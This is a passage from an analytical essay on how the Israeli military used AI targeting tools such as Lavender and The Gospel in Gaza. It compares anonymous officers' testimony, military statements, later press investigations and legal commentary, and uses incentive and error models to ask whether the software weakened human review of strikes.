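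Elliott also compared the testimony with the military's own figures. About 100 hours into the air campaign, the military said it had struck 3,600 targets, or 36 an hour. Mimran had agreed that at most about 50 lawyers were available, working in rotation, and Elliott guessed that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time. He concluded that so few people could not have kept up a diligent review. On his assumptions, each target would get about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time. +972 cites a lower official count of 2,687 targets in the first five days, which would raise the time to about 27 minutes. Either figure is very little time to review a strike on a building full of people, but much longer than 20 seconds. The figures also cover the wrong period for Lavender, because the officers date its blanket approval to more than a week later.

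In a comment below the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that not every target file needs a lawyer's review. He had reviewed thousands, mostly in the slower war in Afghanistan, and said he had several times averted a strike that would have killed civilians. He called legal review of every file a best practice when feasible, but argued that going without it does not prove that an army is careless. This is a fair objection to Elliott's arithmetic, though his own record also suggests that skipping the review may lead to civilian deaths that a lawyer could have prevented.

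### When the mass strikes happened

The officers' dates conflict. If the army approved Lavender's lists wholesale two weeks into the war, that was around 21 October 2023. One source said everyone on those lists was added to the tracking lists when Israeli brigades were entering Gaza, and the ground invasion began on 27 October. But E., another intelligence officer, said the massive bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two of the war, mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

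If E. is right, the mass strikes ended around the time the army gave the approval that supposedly made them possible. Lavender's unchecked lists would then account for much less of the killing than the article suggests, and the looser rules of the first days would account for much more.

The other officers mostly contradict him. B. said the limit on civilian deaths per junior suspect fell after the first week and later rose again, and the later changes would hardly have mattered to his work if strikes on junior suspects had already stopped. A. said the permissive limit for such men lasted for most of his service. The military's totals do not show a sudden drop either. It reported 2,687 targets in the first five days and 15,000 by 10 November, an average of nearly 540 a day at first and about 410 a day over the following month. Those totals can't show whether strikes on junior suspects continued,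 because many strikes were supporting ground troops by the end of October, and nobody has published how many hit the homes of junior suspects.

Most likely, the mass strikes went on for several weeks and E. either remembered them as shorter or saw them end early in his own part of the operation. It's also possible that the approval only formalised what some teams were already doing. The sources agreed that by April 2024 the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets to bomb at home. E. said this was to save bombs. Others cited American pressure, or pointed out that most homes were damaged or destroyed and most people had fled, so the address data no longer worked. These reasons are compatible, and none of them involves the army deciding that its checks had been too weak.

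### How far to trust the witnesses

Readers cannot check where any of these officers served, for how long, or what they saw. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, noted that Fortune could not verify their accounts. Cox wrote that unnamed sources may or may not be unbiased and well informed, and that scholars should treat reporting built on them with extreme caution. He is right that Elliott sometimes treats the testimony as established fact. But a number that only B. has given calls for much more caution than a broad description that dozens of people have given to different newsrooms.

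The witnesses also had reasons to talk. B. said he gave the interview partly because he believed the "disproportionate" killing would help Hamas recruit and make Israelis less safe in the long run. That motive might well have led him to exaggerate how careless the process was. But he also defended Lavender, which he probably would not have done if he had wanted only to discredit it. He said it had "proven itself" and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

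The other officers don't seem to have agreed on a story either. All six echoed, to some degree, the military's complaint that Hamas operates among civilians. One called the junior suspects "garbage targets" but thought bombing them was more ethical than toppling empty high-rises for deterrence. The officers' contradictions over dates also make it less likely that they coordinated their accounts, though it is harder to say what happened as a result.

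A larger problem is that each officer could see only a small part of the system. B. is a good witness to what he did with a name, and a reasonable one to the procedure his superiors gave him. He is a much weaker witness to what other teams did, or to whether someone else had examined a file before it reached him. The military's spokesperson can describe the procedure the whole army was supposed to follow, but his statement that an analyst examines each target does not establish that this happened in B.'s room in October 2023.

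### What later investigations found

The most detailed later account is Dwoskin's (2024) *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, in the Washington Post. It draws on internal documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, most of them anonymous. According to Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, three people told the Post that before the war, Unit 8200's analysts had to verify a finding with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it could enter the bank.

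The check B. described would not meet that rule, because a high rating and a male voice are not two independent sources. But the old rule governed a target bank that contained few homes of junior operatives. When the army decided to attack all junior operatives, it applied a new and lighter procedure to people who had mostly never been through the old one. Staff could have kept requiring two sources for a rocket store and still approved a junior suspect in seconds.

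The Post's reporting also strengthens the case that Lavender rates people, which the military has denied. The Jerusalem Post reports that three people familiar with the systems told the Post that the program, which dates from 2020, scores people. They said it used features from Sariel's book, such as WhatsApp groups and frequent changes of address and phone number, so the link to the book is no longer only a guess. A person's score could also rise if Hamas files named him.

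The Post found disagreement in the senior ranks over whether people checked the software's recommendations properly. Formally, an analyst and a senior officer had to approve each one. But a former senior official said that commanders often could not tell from intelligence reports whether the information came from a person or from AI. "Everything was treated as the same," said another, who doubted that even the person writing the report always knew. Giving officers more time than B.'s 20 seconds would not fix this, because an officer who cannot see where two reports came from may still accept them as independent when the same algorithms produced both.

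According to the Post's sources, an internal audit found that the software could not distinguish between Hamas operatives using "batikh", Arabic for watermelon, as a code word for a bomb and talking about the fruit. It also had trouble with other slang.

Some of the Post's sources had long-standing disputes with the people they criticised. By October 2023, 60 percent of Unit 8200's personnel worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier. Technical staff had displaced Arabic experts, and the unit had dismissed officers who criticised the adoption of AI. Two former senior officers blamed the reliance on AI for Israel's failure to foresee the Hamas attack. These disputes may lead critics to overstate the software's faults and supporters to understate them. The three who described the old two-source rule made a simpler claim, which would be easier for the military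 to refute.

The Post's interviewees also disagreed with +972's about cause and effect. B. describes a demand for targets that pushed staff to lower the threshold. Some people familiar with the military's practices, quoted in All Israel News' *IDF soldiers say AI system known as 'the Gospel' has led*, argued that automation enabled the military to accept more civilian deaths by making it so easy to produce large numbers of targets, including low-level militants. Both could have happened at the same time, and neither group could measure which effect was larger.

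Reporting from 2025 covers the scale of AI use more than checking. An Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025), drawing on internal company data, found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the attack. The officers say the mass bombing of junior suspects had stopped by about then, so this rise is a poor guide to how many targets staff were producing. Racheli Dembinsky, the military's top information technology officer, said that AI had brought "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza, but did not address how carefully people had reviewed its output.

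The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) gives a second-hand account of how certain officers had to be about a target. Its source is Daniels, a former British army officer with strong connections in Israel's military and intelligence services. He said that target officers were content with a probability of about 80 percent, though the figure might be 95 percent for a low-value target and as low as 60 percent for a high-value one. He had heard that the tolerance for errors in the command room was "immensely high". His general point agrees with the +972 officers, but he says the least important targets required the most certainty, while they say junior suspects received the least checking. These accounts could both be true if the army demanded a high rating for junior suspects and then checked nothing else, or if it raised the threshold after 2023. It is also unclear whether Daniels meant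 Lavender's ratings or an officer's overall confidence. If 60 percent was a true probability, two in five of the people attacked on that basis would have been wrongly identified.

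## The case that the tools made targeting more careful

The Israeli military says its software made targeting better as well as faster. "If anything, these tools have minimised collateral damage," it told the Washington Post, in a statement that the NZ Herald carries. It added that they had made a human-led process more accurate. In February 2025 it told the Associated Press, as Fortune reports, that the tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy". The argument is that an analyst who can see more of the relevant intelligence should make fewer mistakes, and that a person still makes every decision. If the process worked this way, officer B., who says he gave each name 20 seconds, either ignored the rules or saw only one step of a longer process.

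### What the military has said

The military's emphasis shifted as criticism grew. In November 2023, its spokesperson praised how quickly The Gospel produced targets. By mid-December, when Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, the military was also claiming that the system reduced civilian casualties (Brumfiel 2023, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, NPR).

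The IDF's reply to the Guardian in April 2024 mostly described how it checked targets. The military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that a person's presence in it did not make him a target. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition and the extra restrictions in the military's directives. Staff also had to weigh the expected military advantage of each target against the expected harm to civilians. The military added that its legal policy on who counts as a lawful target "did not change during the course of the war". That is compatible with its admission to the New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement. The law already allowed Israel to attack a low-ranking member of Hamas's armed wing before the war, but officers say the army did not bomb such men in their homes then.

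In June 2024 the military published a longer account of its procedures. The IDF's current version dates from October 2026, so the wording may have changed. The account describes a standard operating procedure that binds every intelligence officer. Under this procedure, a trained analyst identifies the target and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. Specialists then assess the proposed strike, and an operational commander, not the officers who identify targets, decides whether to go ahead. Nobody may approve strikes "on a category basis" without assessing each one.

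The military's statements address only some of the officers' complaints. In the June statement the military denies that its tools "autonomously select strike targets", but the officers had described a different problem, that people approved Lavender's suggestions without looking into them. The rule that Lavender may not be the sole basis for identifying a militant is also quite weak, since an officer who listens for a male voice technically meets it. The military is stricter about The Gospel, whose suggestions an analyst must explore thoroughly. The April reply is harder to reconcile with B.'s account, because a voice check is not an independent examination of whether a man is a militant.

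It is harder to judge whether staff kept the promise to assess each strike individually. Officers say commanders set a fixed number of civilian deaths they would accept for each junior suspect. Staff could have treated that number as a ceiling and still assessed every strike below it, or they could have treated it as permission for any strike below it, in which case individual assessment meant very little.

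### The target room

*Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, by the Israeli legal scholars Mimran and Dahan (2024), describes a review stage that the officers' accounts mostly leave out. After an intelligence officer proposes a target, legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers go over the file in a target room, where they revise it and sometimes reject it. On this account, Lavender is used to gather intelligence, and several people have a chance to catch its mistakes before anyone drops a bomb.

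Besides his targeting work for the government, Mimran has represented Israel before UN human rights bodies, so he may be inclined to give the military the benefit of the doubt. But he and Dahan call the 20-second check "alarming" if the reports of it are accurate. They also accept that producing targets rapidly when a commander has limited time may fall short of the duty to take every feasible precaution. And they think automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, is hard to avoid when officers work at speed "under constant pressure to act".

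Their description of the target room relies on the military's formal position, and they give no figures for how it worked in October 2023. At the end of the article they recommend separate approval and further examination in the target room in every case, "without exceptions", which suggests they were not certain that the army already did this.

B.'s testimony is consistent with a later stage of review, since someone still had to examine the expected civilian harm. At that stage, reviewers estimate how many bystanders will die and judge whether the target is important enough to justify those deaths. They can do this correctly without discovering that the man named in the file is a civilian. Mimran and Dahan say that reviewers also verify the facts in the file. If they did this for thousands of junior suspects, B.'s 20 seconds would matter much less than critics think.

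### What software could improve

The best argument for the tools starts with how intelligence staff fail without them. One problem is that they have too much to read. The Lieber Institute, a centre at the US military academy at West Point, published *Beyond the Headlines* in 2024, two months before the Lavender story. In it, Mimran, Dahan and two co-authors call AI essential for coping with the data that modern armies collect. They say an Israeli system can do in seconds what would once have taken numerous analysts several weeks.

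According to an estimate in Brumfiel's report, a team of 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, which works out at 60 to 120 officer-days per target. If software did nine-tenths of that work and the army wanted no more targets than before, analysts could still spend six to twelve officer-days checking each one. The gain in care disappears if the army uses the saved time to produce more targets. The military's own phrase, "more targets faster", suggests that it used much of the time that way.

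Staff also lose information, or never see it, because another unit holds it. One unit may have a phone record that places a militant in a house, while another has an informant's report that he moved out in August. The Gospel combines separate datasets. According to Mimran and Dahan, the military says it also shows the analyst the basis for each recommendation in a form they can understand. Christopher Elliott, a critic of the military, accepts that this could be useful. In Opinio Juris he compares the tools to a specialised search engine, and says their results would be a reasonable starting point if enough analysts then investigated every building and person. RUSI also accepts that machine learning could in theory give analysts a more rigorous picture of a target.

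A careful analyst needs evidence against a strike as well as for it, such as signs that a man is not a militant or that his cousins have moved in with him. The military says The Gospel points analysts towards objects that are more likely to have a military link, but it does not mention any function that searches for reasons to drop a target. In 2021, according to JINSA, the military had discarded its intelligence on places that analysts had examined and judged not to be targets.

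Software can also make standards more consistent. Two analysts may read the same file differently, and one analyst may read it differently at the end of a night shift. A model gives the same data the same score each time, and someone can later test its scores against a sample. B., who valued this consistency, told +972 Magazine that the statistical approach "sets you to a certain norm and standard". But if officers lowered the threshold on days without targets, as he also said, two men with identical ratings could have been treated differently depending on how many targets were on the list that morning. Consistent scores can also be wrong if the data behind them is poor, and Human Rights Watch (2024) found that the four tools it examined rely on "faulty data and inexact approximations".

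### "The machine did it coldly"

B. also trusted Lavender over a newly bereaved soldier because the soldiers were angry, himself included. He said everyone he worked with had lost people on 7 October. Critics who want more human judgement in targeting need to address the risk that grieving, furious soldiers may resolve every doubtful case against the suspect. A score calculated from phone records would have been the same on 6 October as on 8 October, provided nobody had changed the data or the model. Lieber Institute contributors made a similar point before B. spoke, arguing that "glorifying human attributes" as a counterweight to demonised machines is "disconnected from reality".

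But before Lavender could produce a list, people had to pick the examples it learned from, decide how broadly to define a Hamas operative and set the threshold. Commanders then decided how many civilians they would accept killing. Anger could affect all of those decisions, and the software would apply the results consistently to thousands of people. B., who was himself bereaved, could approve or stop a strike, and by his own account he spent 20 seconds on each decision.

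He went on: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Grief can make a soldier reckless, but a soldier who has to read about a man's life and family before approving his death may also hesitate. A procedure that spares him the reading removes some of the scope for revenge, but also that chance to hesitate. In the same interview B. said there had been an "illogical" amount of bombing, more than he could remember in any other operation. His remarks are decent evidence that a rating can be a steadier way to choose between two suspects than an angry soldier's judgment, but they do little to show that Lavender led anyone to hold back.

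His comparison also favors the software. Lavender with a voice check may well do better than a grieving soldier acting on instinct, but it is probably no better than the pre-war procedure, which required two independent sources and review by a senior officer and a lawyer. Nobody has published error rates for any of the three.

### Elliott's attempt to reconcile the accounts

Elliott argues in Opinio Juris that the military and the officers contradict each other less than they seem to. They dispute whether Lavender is a database, but both could be describing a program that automatically fills a database with people who match certain criteria. They also agree that a person formally approves each target. Elliott proposes that the military correctly describes what it designed the tools to do and how the process should work, while the officers describe how people used the tools after 7 October.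 On his account, the tools were meant to give analysts something to check, but in the rush they became "a validation tool", and a match in the software counted as the check.

This explains a good deal. Armies often have sound written procedures and staff who cut corners, and the June 2024 statement mainly describes written procedures. Elliott goes further and says the tools became an "accelerant" for collective revenge against Gaza's civilians. His evidence for haste, which includes an estimate of how little time military lawyers had, does not establish that motive.

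Cox, the former military lawyer, objected to much more than the revenge claim. He and Elliott also disagreed about when armies must make a full, formal estimate of civilian harm. Cox said that armies require one only for strikes they plan in advance. For an urgent strike, an air crew or forward observer can make a shorter estimate, and an attack to defend troops may need no formal estimate at all. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza on 8 October, and that the 3,600 targets of the first 100 hours could hardly all have been active rocket launchers. He thought the great majority should have received the full estimate. Elliott's argument is stronger, at least for family homes, because a man asleep in his flat seldom has to be attacked urgently.

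Cox was more convincing about how intelligence and operations staff work together. Elliott had called for a "firewall" between the people who find targets and those who choose the weapons, and feared that Fire Factory had broken it. Cox answered that the two groups work side by side for good reason, and that separating them would put more civilians at risk. Elliott pointed to an Australian inquiry into special forces in Afghanistan, which found that operations staff had intruded into intelligence work and evaded the restraints on targeting. Both men, however, would object if the same people developed, approved and struck a target. Elliott's fear about Fire Factory also has little support. It rests on Mimran and Dahan's description of the system as an "amalgamate" of two stages of targeting, whereas Bloomberg's account says it plans strikes that someone has already approved.

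Cox argued that commanders had learned the law themselves, so not every file needs a lawyer. Elliott replied that Israel itself cites legal review as evidence that its air strikes are lawful, so outsiders may fairly ask how much review there was. He added that a country in shock needed stricter review than usual. Elliott shared B.'s worry about anger, but his remedy was a slower human process.

Neither Cox nor Elliott persuaded the other about whether to trust anonymous sources. Cox said that Elliott was in effect accusing an army of war crimes based on hearsay that no court would accept. Elliott said he trusted the journalists' methods, and that the military's statements matched much of their reporting. The match is narrower than he implies, because the military has not confirmed how long anyone spent reviewing a name. It has confirmed only that the tools exist, that it produced targets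 on a large scale and that it bombed very quickly. Cox suggested that an army that cares about the law used technology to follow it better, but he has just as little direct evidence from the target rooms.

### The records that would settle it

The military could test its account against its own records. The most useful would be the operating procedure in force in October 2023, any orders that changed it for junior suspects, and the computer logs of when analysts opened each file, what else they consulted and when they approved it. Target-room records would show how many proposals reviewers sent back and why. To check the claim that the tools minimised civilian harm, outsiders would also need the number of civilian deaths staff expected from each strike, the number that followed, and comparable figures for targets that analysts found without the software.

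None of this appears in the military's statements to the Guardian or in the June 2024 account, which summarises the procedure without its text or any figures for reviews and rejections. The later press investigations don't point to an official release of such records either. Public knowledge of the internal tests comes from anonymous sources, who described the sample of several hundred Lavender targets and the audit that found trouble with Arabic slang.

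Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the features that raise a person's rating would help militants avoid them. Publishing how often reviewers rejected Lavender's suggestions would reveal far less. If one in ten suggestions was wrong, as the officers say the sample showed, a review that caught every mistake would have removed about 3,700 of 37,000 names. Real reviewers would miss some mistakes, but if they rejected almost nobody, it would be very hard to believe that they had examined each person independently.

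## The case that the tools amplified a demand for numbers

By December 2023, the military was already saying that The Gospel reduced civilian casualties. That month, however, two scholars of military technology, Renic and Schwarz (2023), wrote in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*: "Target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems." They accept that people decide on each strike, but doubt that this protects anyone, because an analyst is unlikely to know what data the system used, how its makers measured success, or how the latest update changed its accuracy.

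Renic and Schwarz borrow an idea from Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist who wrote in 1973 about how people come to take part in mass killing. He used the term routinisation for the way a worker concentrates on the details of a task and seldom has to ask whether the whole thing is right. B., who described himself as "a stamp of approval", fits this well. However, Renic and Schwarz's longer paper, *Crimes of Dispassion*, deals with autonomous weapons, and they agree that The Gospel is not one, so their case about Gaza depends on how staff used the software.

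In an essay for the AI Now Institute in early 2024, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, argues that the bombing strategy Israel chose in Gaza required "an unbroken stream of candidate targets", and that The Gospel supplied it. She also thinks the war shifted the argument for AI targeting from precision to faster destruction. Her main evidence is Hagari's remark that the emphasis was on damage and not accuracy, but he was talking about the bombing in general. The military promised speed but never stopped claiming precision. Three weeks after Hagari's remark, a senior intelligence official said in a statement quoted by +972 Magazine that The Gospel produced targets for precise strikes, "causing great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to non-combatants".

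Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that AI systems reflect the incentives of the institutions that build and use them, which is close to the amplification argument. He is less reliable on the software itself, and lists Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, among the systems used to pick targets in Gaza.

The argument is that superiors judge staff by how many targets they produce, because they can't easily count how many are correct. Software then removes most of the work that used to keep the count low. Checking becomes the slowest part of the job, so staff cut it to produce more targets.

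### What superiors could count

A commander can know by evening how many targets his staff delivered that day, but checking how many were right requires finding out who died in each house and whether the man named in the file was a militant. Noah Sylvia notes in RUSI that, according to +972, the army abolished damage assessments for strikes on junior militants. If so, a mistake about one of these men would not have shown up in any figure.

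The claim that superiors judged staff by output came from one person in the targets division. New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure of October 7* gives a more concrete account, taken from a 2019 Haaretz report, in which senior leaders rewarded analysts who produced many new targets with field trips and vacation days. The leaders also tacitly penalised analysts for time spent on "validation", the internal step of rechecking earlier assessments. One analyst said everyone knew that looking at every target in depth would keep them there for two weeks, so in many cases "it becomes a sort of automatic activity".

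This account is second-hand, but it describes a specific reward, which the man from the targets division did not. It also predates Lavender, so the incentive did too. In The Independent, air force members describe a culture of "destroy, destroy, destroy" that rewards people for identifying new targets. They also say the military regularly bases strikes on intelligence that can be well over a year old. These sources are anonymous too, but the claim no longer depends on one man's account.

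In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law is now that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The number of target files was once a fair guide to useful work, because each file took so many officer-days that nobody could produce hundreds without investigating anything. Once software could fill in most of a file, a high count no longer showed that anyone had investigated.

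In their 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who divide their effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, and who may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

In a simple version of the model for target staff, an analyst spends effort t₁ on producing files and t₂ on checking them, and his tiredness depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. He receives a reward b for each unit of t₁ and nothing for t₂, because nobody can see how well he checks. Moving an hour from checking to producing earns him b without tiring him more, so he moves every hour he can. The size of b hardly matters, and a few days' leave or an end to an officer's shouting would be enough. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when the unmeasured task is essential, the employer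 may do best to offer no reward for output.

The model is too simple, because real analysts care about more than leave. Some will check targets because they fear killing the wrong person, and others because they take pride in the work. But an analyst who checks carefully is still at a disadvantage if his superiors look only at how many targets he produces.

### When checking becomes the slow step

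A former military leader told the Washington Post, in a report the NZ Herald republished, that image recognition cut a week of searching satellite photographs to 30 minutes. If a week means 40 hours and checking the result takes one more, skipping the check would have saved about 2 percent of the work before the software and saves two-thirds of it now. An analyst who skips the check can now deliver three times as many targets, so it looks like the obstacle even though it takes no longer than before.

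Tal Mimran, who describes the target room as a real safeguard, told the Post that AI was a "game-changer" for pace but, he thought, not for quality. The faster work also mostly produced less important targets because, according to +972's sources, most senior Hamas officials go into tunnels when a war begins, leaving relatively junior men for the software to help find at home.

The Post also found evidence that the military reduced its checks on Lavender's predictions. Before the war, staff needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction. Two people familiar with the work said the military reduced this to one at the outset of the war. An intelligence officer said that in some cases poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times staff only had to establish that the target was male, which matches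 what B. told +972. This person accepted halving the work "because it's war", but said the problem was that "then they sometimes cut all the work."

The word "sometimes" suggests that practice varied between teams or weeks, which would help explain why the military describes a thorough procedure and B. describes almost none.

Staff took similar shortcuts when they estimated civilian harm. The intelligence officer said his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza from the district's occupancy rate, which the software estimated from phones. The system marked a building green if occupancy was 25 percent or less, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb it. Without AI, he said, the military might have phoned residents to ask if they were home, which would have been more accurate but taken far longer.

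Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) argues that under such conditions the person in the loop can become "nominal input", which is consistent with experiments on automation bias. The Post's account suggests something more deliberate, at least for Lavender, since somebody presumably decided to change the rule from requiring two sources to requiring one.

### An illustration with invented numbers

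A small model shows how volume and checking combine. Let n be the number of proposed targets, q the share that are wrong, and c the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one. Then:

wrong strikes = n × q × (1 − c)

If an officer spends 20 minutes on each target, he gets through 24 in an eight-hour shift. If 10 percent of those targets are wrong and he catches 80 percent of the errors, there are about 0.5 wrong strikes per shift (24 × 0.1 × 0.2). If his superiors then want 48 targets per shift and he more or less stops checking, he catches almost no errors and there are about 4.8 wrong strikes (48 × 0.1), ten times as many from twice as many targets.

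Most of the increase comes from dropping the check. Doubling the targets and keeping the old check would have given about 1 wrong strike, while dropping the check and keeping 24 targets would have given 2.4. The officer could also have spent ten minutes checking each of the 48 targets, and if that caught half the errors, there would have been 2.4 wrong strikes instead of 4.8. The number reaches 4.8 only if someone decides that the check isn't worth doing.

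His superior, who sees only the number of approved targets, sees it rise from about 22 to 48.

The model leaves a lot out. It keeps q fixed, although lowering the rating threshold would probably raise it, and it counts only misidentified targets, not the families who die alongside a man whom the army identified correctly. But it does show how the military can truthfully say that each target is more likely to be correct while its critics truthfully say that more people are dying by mistake. Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, complains in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that his critics, Schwarz and Renic among them, never make clear whether they reject comparing humans with machines or just expect machines to do worse. For target lists, the comparison is worth making but incomplete, because the number of mistakes also depends on the number of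 targets. If software halves the error rate and triples the number of targets, and reviewers catch the same share of mistakes as before, wrong strikes still rise by half.

### Did the software set the pace?

The figures that +972 collected for Israel's Gaza campaigns don't show that the air force struck faster once it had these systems. If the systems naturally led to more targets, the pace of strikes should have risen.

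| Start of campaign | Days | Targets struck | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| November 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| July 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| May 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| October 2023 | first 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

In 2021 the air force had The Gospel and a division of hundreds of people producing targets, yet it struck fewer targets a day than in 2012, when it had neither. The comparison is rough because the campaigns had different aims, but the software by itself did not push the rate up. The rate rose sharply after 7 October 2023, when commanders wanted far more strikes and loosened the rules to get them.

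The demand could also shape the search for targets without AI. A source who took part in earlier offensives told +972 that his superiors asked for high-rises "with half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas". They had already chosen the kind of building they wanted to destroy and needed a justification to record.

But software probably helped sustain the pace. The Jerusalem Post notes that the air force had run short of targets in earlier Gaza conflicts, partly because militants moved once fighting began. In 2023 it was still hitting hundreds a day after a month. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* reports that Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the next eight months combined, though the military still had its software in those months. This evidence suggests much more strongly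 that the software amplified the demand for targets than that it created it.

### What Unit 8200 gave up

Careful checking also takes people who can recognise a mistake, such as someone who knows Gazan Arabic and may realise that a suspicious phone call is about a family dinner. Critics say that Unit 8200, which did much of the work on the targeting software, had shed many such people as it shifted to data science, and that this had also weakened it before the Hamas attack.

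There is decent evidence that Unit 8200 lost skills. Besides cutting Arabic specialists, it disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining, three people told the Post. Yossi Sariel had predicted in his book that technology could replace 80 percent of intelligence analysts who specialised in foreign languages within five years. Yet an audit of one language-processing tool found it less accurate than a human officer. *The Elephant in the Room When Discussing Intelligence Failures*, from the Israeli security think tank INSS, makes a similar complaint about intelligence work in general, saying it has pushed language and culture aside as "background material".

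The military seems to have accepted part of this. Its inquiry listed overreliance on technological surveillance among the failures behind 7 October, according to the Center for Israel Education (2025). The Japan Times reported in 2025 that military intelligence planned to rely less on technology, revive an Arabic recruitment programme in high schools and train all its troops in Arabic and Islam. These plans suggest the military believes it lost some expertise by relying on technology.

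It is much harder to show that the lost skills caused the failure to foresee the attack, because Unit 8200 still understood Hamas well enough to warn of it. The unit obtained Hamas's invasion plan, known as "Jericho Wall", more than a year before the attack and turned it into an intelligence report in 2022, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*. The head of the Operations Division was never briefed on it. Weeks before the attack, as Harding (2024) recounts in *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again*, the unit described Hamas training to raid Israel and take 200 to 250 hostages; Hamas took 251. A sergeant in the unit, known as V, wrote to senior intelligence officers that Jericho Wall was "no longer a plan only on paper", according to the Institute for Defense Analyses.

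Harding, a former CIA analyst, thinks Israel's leaders saw the training as a sign of what Hamas wanted, not of what it could do. Jones and Pinfold, in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, blame agencies for deferring to mistaken assumptions and to priorities set by the Prime Minister's Office, though they also criticise the over-reliance on technical intelligence. Surveillance soldiers on the Gaza border also say their superiors ignored them, which Unit 8200's reorganisation can't explain because they weren't part of the unit. AI can't explain the similar mistake Israel made before the 1973 Yom Kippur War either. According to Bar (2024), in *7 October*, Unit 8200's commander warned his staff two weeks before the Hamas attack that this mistake could recur.

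In a stronger version of the critics' argument, the emphasis on technology eroded the ability of low-level analysts in Unit 8200 to go over their bosses' heads and warn senior commanders directly. Two former senior leaders told the Post that this had happened, and that an experienced analyst who had surfaced the invasion plans couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. This could explain only part of why accurate warnings from junior staff were not acted on, because senior officers also ignored juniors in units that had not reorganised around AI.

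The official inquiries have not settled the matter. Ynet reports that a review of the army's investigations rated the investigation into coordination among intelligence units, including Unit 8200, as partial or lacking in conclusions. In Ynet's *October 7 was not an accident—it was a disease*, Sariel admits he failed but also blames something that "spread through the military".

The reorganisation probably left fewer people who could question how the software interpreted conversations used in targeting. But no source shows that the specialists who left would have worked on target files or been given time to object.

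### Using the same tools to check

The strongest objection to the amplification argument is that the software does not require an army to check targets less. Sylvia, who concludes that Israel used AI to "expand and expedite" its targeting, still says that failures of accuracy "must be blamed solely on human choices". He says a careful army with similar tools would set a high rating threshold and have analysts corroborate each identification through another kind of intelligence. After a strike, it would find out who had died and feed the result back into the model. Renic and Schwarz disagree, arguing that systems focused on speed and scale "will forever make difficult" any restraint.

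Sylvia has the better argument, given the strike rates in 2021 and the number of staff the military had. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers ran the target factory around the clock early in the war, and that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. Working eight hours a day each, 300 soldiers could complete 480 five-hour reviews a day, more than the air force's daily average of 429 strikes. Not all 300 vetted targets, but many of the targets struck also came from other sources, such as ground troops under fire. The military may well have had enough people to carefully review every family home it bombed, but it did not have enough to review every name on Lavender's list that carefully, since 37,000 five-hour reviews would have taken the 300 soldiers 77 days.

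Sylvia's version would need different incentives. The simplest change would be to stop rewarding the target count, as Holmström and Milgrom's result suggests. They also recommend putting easily measured work and hard-to-measure work into separate jobs. In a target room, the reviewer would then answer to someone other than the commander who wants more targets, and would lose nothing by sending a file back. Rewarding him for each rejection would be a mistake, since he could earn more by rejecting good files.

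A military could also make correctness easier to measure. Each week, a separate team could investigate a random sample of approved files from scratch. The team could also slip in files on people it knows to be civilians and record who approves them, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto screeners' monitors. After a strike, analysts could compare the file with reports from journalists and Gaza's health ministry. Sylvia thinks this comparison would be fairly easy.

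Measurement alone would not be enough, though. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of Lavender's names by hand, then took that as a reason to stop checking the rest.

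## The case that commanders' rules mattered more than software

Several experts trace much of the killing in Gaza to human decisions, like the one to stop checking after one good sample. Commanders chose which people counted as targets, where staff could bomb them and how many of their relatives could die with them. On this view, Lavender and The Gospel helped the army carry out those choices faster, but the war would have been different under different orders, even with the same software.

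+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, published within weeks of the Lavender story, collects several versions of the argument. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, said that the technology was a problem but that the way the army used it came down to "human decisions". Brian Merchant, a technology reporter, said AI gives militaries "a rationale to be more violent" and to pursue an agenda they already had. But if commanders would have held back without that rationale, the software mattered more than he seems to suggest. Mona Shtaya of the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy went further and said violence had increased since Israel started relying on these systems, a claim that fits poorly with the modest strike rate of May 2021.

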